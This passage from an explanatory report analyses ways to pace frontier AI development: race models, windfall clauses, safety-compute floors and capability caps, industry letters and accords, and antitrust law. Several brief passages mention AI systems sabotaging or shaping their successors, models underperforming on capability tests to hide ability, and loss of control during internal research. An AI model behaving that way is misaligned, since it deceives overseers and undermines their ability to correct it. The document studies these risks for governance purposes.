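Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay's effects. If Anthropic finishes six weeks later than two otherwise level rivals, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from about 75 to 74 percent. If all three developers waited six weeks, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 72 percent. These figures assume that the six weeks come from a slower takeoff, with safety research continuing throughout. A delay in pretraining may set the company back by less than that, since it can keep improving its methods and existing models while it waits, and then train a better model in January than it would have in November.

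So far Anthropic does not seem to have lost its investors' confidence over the delay. Its shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. One day's trading in a newly listed share is poor evidence, but a rise is not what one would expect if investors thought a six-week delay could lose Anthropic the race.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. That makes them easier to adopt but also to drop, so rivals have less reason to count on them. A rival in Gan's model slows down because it expects its competitor to stay slow for the whole takeoff period, so a delay that might end in January would hardly change its plans.

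### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

The 2013 race model shows what such a promise could do. If three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2. Its payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1. The runner-up would lose anyway, so by withdrawing it gives up only the threat of overtaking the leader. The leader is then 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival and can choose total safety, which raises its own payoff to 1 and the runner-up's to 0.5.

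But the promise is hard to keep. Once the leader has slowed down to be totally safe, the runner-up could return to the race and win with a safety level of just under 0.9, an outcome worth more to it than 0.5. The leader, knowing this, would not slow down for a promise alone. This is a good reason for the charter to include assisting as well as stopping, since a company that handed its researchers and chips to the leader could not easily take them back.

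The conditions are the weaker part of the commitment. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and if it decided the rival was, it would have to end its own project. The trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival reaches AGI within two years, is also better suited to a race with a clear leader. If companies are a few months apart, OpenAI will usually have much the same chance as the rival, and the clause doesn't specify how far ahead the rival must be.

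### Giving away the prize

A developer that signs a windfall clause promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this proposal, made by other researchers in 2020, to the 2013 model by having the winner give away a fraction *τ* of the prize. Each team has a "donation enmity" *d*, which is 0 if it likes the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

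Donations narrow the gap between winning and losing. If every team signs, the race proceeds as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*),

and the leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number. Take a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. Without a clause, the leader's safety is 0.4. If both teams pledge half the prize it is 0.64, and if they pledge 71 percent it reaches 1. At that point the leader's payoff is 0.71, compared with 0.4 without the clause. It keeps less of the prize but is certain that the prize will exist.

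Bova and colleagues find that developers gain from signing under a wide range of conditions, and gain the most when the race is most dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, teams that don't know who is ahead do better with a full pledge as long as their donation enmity, *d*, is below about 0.4. If they already know their positions, some clause benefits both and ensures total safety whenever *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. For the leader above, that limit is 0.71, so it would sign even if it valued a donated prize at only 29 percent of one it kept. A leader that is already totally safe gains nothing by signing.

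Their clause binds a developer only if all its competitors have signed, so one company's signature has no effect on it or its competitors until the last one signs. We can also use their payoffs to calculate what a company would achieve by binding itself whether or not the others sign. The table keeps the lead and enmities the same and assumes that signatories pledge the whole prize.

| Who pledges | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
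|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leader only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Runner-up only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If only the leader pledges, defeat becomes less painful for the runner-up, so the leader can be slightly safer, but the leader ends up worse off. A pledge by the runner-up alone does far more for safety, because the runner-up then has little to gain from overtaking and the leader no longer has to hurry. The runner-up also benefits. This result is fragile, though. If the runner-up is less averse to giving the prize away, with a donation enmity of 0.2, it is more willing to overtake, and the leader's safety reaches only 0.53.

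Gan's model also supports the general idea. Cutting the prize to a third of its baseline size would slow the race as much as halving the contest sensitivity, which lowers the risk to 49 percent. A clause committing all three developers to donate two thirds of the prize would have this effect if they placed no value on the donations.

All of this works only if rivals believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They respond that developers have a lot to gain from finding credible ways to commit. That is true before the race is over, but it gives the winner no reason to pay afterwards.

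### The case for moving first

One argument for acting alone is that a leading developer can give up some of its lead without falling behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. 80,000 Hours replies that pausing will soon set a company back further. A company that pauses for a month today gives its rivals a month's head start, but once AI systems do all the research, a rival could make several months' worth of progress in that time. The gap in capability would grow, as 80,000 Hours argues, but the gap in months need not.

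Rising prices are a reason to slow down early, as is the lasting value of early safety research in Gan's model. It is unclear, though, whether research on weaker models carries over to stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not yet deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. If he is right, the best time to use a lead is in the months just before crunch time.

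Amodei's main argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that a company can influence others by example. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to adopt it. He explains how this works through hiring in the most detail. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

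thezvi accepts that the hiring effect is real but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic runs two races at once and draws rivals into both, a poor trade if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. A company could also set an example from second place, where it would do less to speed up the field.

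The evidence so far is that rivals quickly copy commitments that demand little of them. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Yet thezvi reports that neither company has fully delivered, because both have intellectual property to protect. Delaying training would demand much more of a rival than promising access, so whether rivals copy a delay is a better test of the argument.

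A developer can also influence its rivals by publishing safety techniques, which Amodei expects other companies to adopt. This could make one developer's safety research far more valuable than its restraint. Suppose the developer that raised its safety share to 20 percent of all compute published everything it learned, and its rivals could use all of it. Safety knowledge would then grow 1.5 times as fast at all three developers. In Gan's model, that would lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent if nobody sped up. Racing developers would speed up, to a research share of 78 percent, but the risk would still fall to 59 percent, about as low as when one developer almost stops its capability research. The assumption that rivals can use every finding is optimistic, because methods that suit one company's models may not work on another's.

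According to Diario TI, Amodei believes the rules need to be mandatory because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a law, but they are milder than the law he proposes. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model helps to build its successors. For much more capable models, he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, and a regulator could extend that period.

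## Minimum safety shares and caps on capability research

Amodei's waiting period would limit when a developer may use a new model in its own research. Other proposals would limit how a developer divides its compute. A floor is the smallest share it must give to safety research, and a ceiling is the largest share it may give to capability research. Compute spent on safety can't train a stronger model, but capability research can still grow under a floor because developers also use compute to serve customers. A developer could move some of that compute to research, meet the floor and do more capability research.

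### How a safety floor leaks

Gan tests minimum safety shares in his model of three racing developers by fixing a higher safety share for all three and letting each choose its capability research again. Every share in the table is a share of all compute, and the fifth column follows from his equations.

| Safety share | Capability research they choose | Left for customers | Risk in the race | Risk if capability research stayed at 50% | Risk if a common rule also set the speed |
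|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

The developers speed up because a minimum safety share makes delay less valuable to them. When they have more safety knowledge, another month of delay removes less hazard, while arriving early is worth as much as before. At a minimum of 25 percent, they would go even faster, but safety and capability research already use all the compute, leaving none for customers. This can only happen in a model where developers earn nothing from serving customers. A real company needs that revenue and would stop shifting compute to research before customers had none.

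The floor still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, but it would have lowered it by 29 if nobody had sped up, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The loss is similar if safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. When Gan doubles the knowledge that a month of safety research adds, the risk would fall to 32 percent at the old speed, but it falls only to 44 percent because the developers raise capability research to 95 percent.

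Speed matters much more than the safety share in this model. Once a common rule sets the jointly best speed, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk by less than 2 points. That rule stretches the takeoff period to more than five years, though, and the proposals below would buy much less time. A ceiling of 15 percent is closer to what people have suggested. Gan's equations give these results if all three developers are bound by the same rule and do as much capability research as it allows:

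| Rule | Safety share | Capability research | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Floor of 25% | 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Ceiling of 15% | 5% | 15% | 25 months | 58% |
| Both | 25% | 15% | 25 months | 25% |

A minimum safety share and a cap on capability research are about equally effective alone, and achieve far more together. Safety knowledge equals the speed of learning multiplied by the months spent learning. The minimum share makes learning 62 percent faster, and the cap gives developers seven more months to learn.

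### Can safety research use a quarter of the compute?

The 62 percent figure rests on Gan's assumption that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. Gan also assumes that progress on the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the compute makes it 2.2 times as fast. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI safety research.

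A minimum safety share loses most of its value if safety research can't absorb that much compute. Suppose only a tenth of the learning depended on dedicated compute. With capability research held at 50 percent, a minimum safety share of 25 percent would then leave the risk at 69 percent instead of 46 percent. A 15 percent cap on capability research would still lower the risk to 58 percent, because it gives all safety work more time, including work that needs few chips. Doubt that more compute would help safety researchers is therefore a reason to prefer a cap to a minimum share, but not to reject both.

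The AI Futures Project thinks that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either in advance, to solve a scientific problem, or while a model is running, to monitor it better. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, though this describes what researchers do now, when compute for safety is scarce. Automated research labour could also change how much compute safety research needs, because a developer that once lacked people for safety projects can now assign agents to them. Someone still has to judge whether the results are right.

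The agents may also be worse at safety research than at other research. thezvi reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is typical of the strongest models, devoting a quarter of a developer's compute to safety would produce less than a quarter of its useful research.

### Who gives up the compute

A floor does not specify where the extra safety compute comes from. Gan's second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, addresses this question in a setting where a regulator sets a single developer's compute shares. The regulator minimises risk subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

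Suppose first that the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers. If customers' share of all compute falls permanently from 45 to 35 percent, the safety share can rise from 5 to almost 15 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Timing also matters, though less than the amount. Under the best rule Gan finds, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps back to 5 percent by halfway through the climb in capability. This lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss of services to customers. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the rule lowers it to 14 percent. Early safety work protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose least at the beginning, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

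If the share moved to safety comes from capability research instead of customers, each percentage point delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety research more time, so a point taken from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. But customers still wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished.

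How much that second wait costs them depends on how much of the released compute they can use. Gan compares two extremes:

- If customers can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end of the takeoff period. Delay is then expensive, and customer funding removes about a third more hazard for each unit of service lost.
- If they can use none of it, perhaps because the chips are suited to training and not to serving models, their share stays at 45 percent. Capability research is then the cheaper source by a similar margin.

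If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, the compute for extra safety research should come from their share. Below that break-even point, some should come from capability research as well.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The more compute customers have already given up, the more they value the next unit, so an ambitious safety programme has to draw on capability research. Once the regulator allows customers to lose about 30 percent of their services, capability research is the better source of compute even if customers could use every released chip. It is also the better source if the developer starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research, because a cut then delays the developer less.

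Anthropic may be above that line. According to its accounts, at least 62 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent did in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 figures that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. This is reasonable but uncertain, because the 73 percent also covers other work, and capability research alone could still be under 64 percent. The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate Gan has to assume. If that value falls more slowly than he assumes, the extra safety compute should come from the compute that serves customers, even when customers could use none of the released compute.

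The advice to do safety research early is more robust. It would fail if safety research became much more productive as models improved, which is the premise of the argument for doing capability research first. Gan finds that productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before the best plan could, at any point, raise safety compute relative to customer compute. However, he assumes that knowledge gained from weak models works just as well on strong ones.

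The 51 percent figure supports a minimum safety share only if capability research stays at 50 percent. In a race, the regulator would therefore also need to cap capability research, even if only at its current share.

### Floors that work as a ceiling

The most detailed scheme of this kind is the second of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A developer would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and the agents that carry them out.

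The customer floor indirectly caps capability research by limiting the compute left for it. It is easier to audit than a direct cap because the auditor only has to confirm that 70 percent of the compute really serves outsiders, not decide which research improves capabilities. A developer could still get around the floor by training on its customers' conversations or by paying another company to generate training data with the developer's own models. The AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

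It also expects some of the safety compute to advance capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5 percent of all compute on capability research would. Under Gan's equations, with safety research at 25 percent and capability research at an effective 10 percent, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the risk is 19 percent. With the same safety floor but no customer floor, the risk is 54 percent.

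The obvious way to evade a minimum safety share is to label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to tell apart, because the company knows much more about the work. It proposes requiring the developer to publish the results and, with a few approved exceptions, the code of everything it runs on the safety compute, so that the regulator can check publication instead of purpose. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor.

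Publication also has a drawback. Safety researchers often need to work with a company's newest models and training methods, and the company won't let them if the code will become public. Their work might then be easy to verify but of little use for the most important models. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details. It would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent of compute, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capability research, and raise the share to 25 percent only once the arrangement produced more safety progress than capability progress. Compute donated to non-profit safety groups would also count toward the minimum.

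Gan's second paper gives another reason to take the overlap seriously. In his model, a regulator commits to fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. If it doesn't know whether safety work also advances capabilities, its rule can be up to 5.9 percentage points riskier than the one it would have chosen had it known. Knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce this worst case. When safety work speeds up capabilities, customers lose less from a required safety share, so an informed regulator would set a higher one.

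### A 15 percent ceiling and a 25 percent pledge

Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a developer's compute from January 2027, with no minimum share for safety. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems' research makes them better at further AI research, by one year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

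In Gan's model, a 15 percent ceiling on capability research produces a delay of only seven months. This estimate is compatible with Dean and Larsen's because Gan's ceiling begins with the takeoff period and lowers capability research from 50 percent, whereas Dean and Larsen's would begin earlier and their example developer devotes 66 percent to it. Both estimates come from models that leave out competitors not bound by the rule.

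In one illustration of a milder cut, capability research falls to 20 percent of all compute. Of the 46 percentage points it loses, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse and 7 to other research, which grows from 4 to 11 percent. Other research need not concern safety, so a developer could comply without doing more safety research than before. This would matter less in Gan's model, where a ceiling alone still gives the existing safety work more time.

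In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) makes a much more modest suggestion. Companies would promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the takeoff period ends at 210.

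ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety accounts for something like 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The trigger rests on a second analogy. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which makes a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. The Chernobyl disaster, at 700 billion dollars, cost roughly 120 to 230 times as much as the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd treats as the worst AI attack so far. ptd admits that the rule for danger is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". What nuclear plants spend on safety reveals little about what AI developers should, because engineers know how to make a reactor safer by spending more on it.

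The bigger problem is that the pledge would take effect after most of the time for research had passed, because by ptd's rule 205 points is a single doubling of danger before the end of the takeoff period. In Gan's model, if capability research stays at 50 percent, a safety floor of 25 percent in force from the start lowers the risk from 75 to 46 percent. If the floor starts halfway through the climb in capability, after 15 of the 18 months, the risk is still 72 percent.

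ptd concedes that the pledge is far from enough, and defends it as something companies might really agree to that would set a precedent. That is a fair argument for making a promise now, but it works just as well for a smaller share that starts immediately. The AI Futures Project recommends exactly this, a pilot with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent, because companies and auditors need to practise.

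| | AI Futures Project | Dean and Larsen | ptd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | At most 15% for capability research | At least 25% for safety |
| Base | All compute | All compute | "Compute", probably all of it |
| Trigger | Roughly when AI fully automates coding, with a pilot now | January 2027 | 205 points on the ECI |
| Binding force | US government requirement, checked by auditors | Audited disclosures first, possibly regulation later | Company promises, or government pressure |
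| Evidence | The project's forecasting model and its authors' judgement | A rough estimate of the delay | Analogies with nuclear power |

The same safety share can look much larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured against research compute or total compute. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a developer that uses 55 percent of its compute for research, a third of research compute is 18 percent of total compute. The AI Futures Project's scheme gives safety 25 percent of total compute and capability research only 5 percent, so safety receives 83 percent of research compute.

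### Is a share the right target?

The AI Futures Project considers fixed shares a second-best tool, partly because they slow developers down at the wrong time. When models are weak, research depends mostly on compute. Later, the models' own ability drives it, and a developer that has been held back also has more chips by then. Gan's equations support this. A 15 percent ceiling delays the end of the takeoff period by 7.4 months, and 6.8 of those months come in the first half of the climb in capability. The second half, which holds three quarters of the hazard at full speed, takes 3.5 months instead of 2.9.

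Whether this is a defect depends on how valuable the early months are. The AI Futures Project considers late months more valuable because the AI systems available then can help more with safety research. In Gan's model, early months are highly valuable because whatever researchers learn in them protects every later AI model. The first view favours a safety share that starts low and rises, while the second favours one that starts above a third and falls. Developers could now collect evidence on how well safety findings carry over from one generation of models to the next, which would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

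Restricting which models may do research would slow the later stage more. The AI Futures Project suggests letting developers use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. This limits the quality of automated research labour rather than its quantity. The faster models improve, the further behind the permitted agents fall, so the rule has most effect in a fast and dangerous takeoff and little if progress is slow. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule for that reason. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to recognise which uses of a model count as AI research, and an exception for safety research would bring back the problem of relabelling.

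A minimum share also doesn't guarantee that the safety research is any good. If a company catches its models trying to make the next model loyal to them, safety depends on whether it withdraws the model and waits for a fix, and it could meet every floor without doing so. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's probability of causing a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would cap it, for example at 1 percent a month. Even this limit is very loose by the standards of other industries, since three companies that each ran that risk for 17 months would together reach a probability of 40 percent. It would still be a tight constraint at the end of Gan's scenario, where each of the three racing developers adds a risk of about 12 percent a month during the last three months.

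Unlike a compute share, such a limit would reward a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient design. It also depends on assessors who can estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for a low estimate. A government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule about compute that applies equally to everyone. Because the assessors look only at the coming period, a company might neglect research that would bring benefits years later, which a safety floor protects better.

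Fist and colleagues also prefer to start from risk. They would define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, then give developers that pass it incentives to move resources from their riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. They set no percentage. This approach would place no burden on companies if the danger never appears, but a regulator would have to work out the incentives when it has the least time. Fist and colleagues are also not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm.

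A cap could apply to progress itself. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure that could help to pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. A limit on how fast perplexity may fall would leave a company free to choose how much of its research labour goes to safety. But it would miss improvements from post-training and from better tools for agents, so the company would have a strong reason to look for gains there.

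The AI Futures Project would combine the approaches, starting with the easiest. Compute floors come early because auditors can check them with little preparation, and a risk limit would follow once assessors are good enough to run it. In the meantime, regulators would measure the abilities of each company's internal models and raise or lower the floors if progress was faster or slower than intended. Companies could make their models underperform on the tests, but the project thinks auditors would probably catch this, for instance by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

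## Voluntary accords, competition law and legislation

Floors, ceilings and risk limits work in Gan's calculations because all three developers keep to them. In practice, either the developers have to agree on a limit or a government has to impose one. Either way, the limit changes the equilibrium only if it binds every leading developer, others can see a breach, and a developer loses more than it gains by breaching it.

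### How costly a breach has to be

In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma based on RAND's model, a developer gains 14 by racing instead of holding back when its rival holds back, and 24 when its rival races. If a penalty for racing is certain to be imposed, a penalty of more than 14 turns the game into a stag hunt, and one of more than 24 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If auditors catch only half of all breaches, both thresholds double.

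Strict limits are harder to enforce than mild ones. The table applies Gan's payoff formula to three developers under a common rule. Two obey the rule, while the third secretly chooses the research share that maximizes its own payoff, and nobody punishes that developer.

| Capability research under the rule, share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe if all comply | Gain in expected payoff from cheating alone |
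|---|---|---|
| 15% | 58% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.06% | 6% | 70% |

Under the strictest rule, the cheater would raise its research share to about 4 percent and finish almost three years before the others. Deterring it would require a penalty of about 40 percent of what it would then expect to earn, or more than 80 percent if it had an even chance of escaping. Under the 15 percent ceiling, a penalty of about 3 percent would be enough, because the extra danger to the cheater's own business would cancel most of its gain from speed. A modest limit could therefore hold under weak enforcement, though most of the risk would remain. These figures depend on Gan's rather mild contest. If a lead of a few weeks decided who won, cheating on a modest limit would also be very profitable.

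A developer that never joins the agreement has the same opportunity as the cheater, and no penalty reaches it.

### The letter and the three steps

Employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on 28 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

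The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who wanted different things. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

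The letter commits nobody to anything, so it meets none of the three conditions. It could still change what developers believe about each other, which Schulman considered its main value. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that can't risk slowing down alone. If their situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the letter doesn't help. If it is a stag hunt, the letter might help by making each developer more confident that its rivals would hold back.

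In early September, three state lawmakers called for a firmer arrangement. Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, who led the passage of their states' AI safety laws, urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They argue that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

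Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September and proposed three steps. The first is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks, and considers embedding them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third is for governments to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify them.

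The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of possible limits for the second step. A model that showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into software without help, would have to pass certain alignment tests before the company developed it further. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The last of these would directly restrict automated research labour.

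Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, though Altman and Musk did not endorse all of it, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about a race in automated research, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it. Rivals would also see less of each other's progress, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

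Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that companies needed to act together. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his argument that companies have strong reasons to fix their models' behaviour themselves, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harms that customers notice, but it doesn't cover a loss of control during internal research, which customers would not see in time and which would harm people who had bought nothing.

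Companies accepted evaluators more readily than any other part of the plan, and evaluators help only with the second condition. They can reveal that a company has broken a limit, but no limit was in place.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

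The accord covers five large US developers of frontier models, more than any earlier commitment to pacing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord sets no limit on pace or capability research and no minimum share for safety, so a company could comply with every clause while developing AI as fast as it can. It also has no common auditor, no common testing method and no penalties.

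The accord may still lower the risk somewhat, because effective monitoring reduces the hazard at any speed of development. A board committee that already receives audit reports could also oversee a speed limit if someone later set one. But for now the accord does not change the reward for racing.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

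An agreement among AI companies to develop new models more slowly closely resembles a restriction on output. Holland & Knight warns that if a court classified it as a restriction with no other purpose, even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save it. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

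There are good arguments that pacing is not a cartel. A cartel usually cuts supply to raise prices, whereas a ceiling on capability research leaves more compute for customers. In Gan's model, a ceiling of 15 percent would free 35 percent of all compute. Customers would get more service now but wait longer for better models, and a court would have to weigh the two. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. According to Clubic, he thinks the law already protects such agreements as restraints that accompany a legitimate collaboration. These arguments matter only if the court applies the rule of reason.

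The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint ventures for research, development and production, which courts must judge under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. A safety laboratory run jointly by several companies could qualify. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, such as a cap on each company's own capability research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect confidential information.

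A safety floor could breach competition law if developers also agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that carmakers worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An agreement that every developer will give safety at least 10 percent of its compute is easier to defend than one that fixes the share at exactly 10 percent, because a fixed share would stop developers from competing on safety.

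Officials have so far seen no need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the agencies could issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, or review particular plans in advance.

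The companies also disagreed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, while Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations. Both may be right, because they had different conversations in mind. Companies can probably share a technique for catching deceptive models under existing law, but an agreement on how much compute to put into training raises much greater antitrust concerns. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

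The cooperation that carries the least legal risk also does the least to slow the race. In Gan's model, developers that gain safety knowledge without any limit on speed move faster and lose part of the benefit.

Official guidance would not remove the risk, because private plaintiffs can sue too. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they claim that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. They date the agreement to the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and so are using the signatories' explanation of why they need to coordinate as evidence that they did. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety, but object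 to private companies arranging it.

If Congress or a regulator set the limit, the companies would not need an agreement with each other, and most of this problem would disappear.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 Amodei and Altman both published essays about limits, but only Amodei's proposed a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, the government could block unsafe ones, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The law would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

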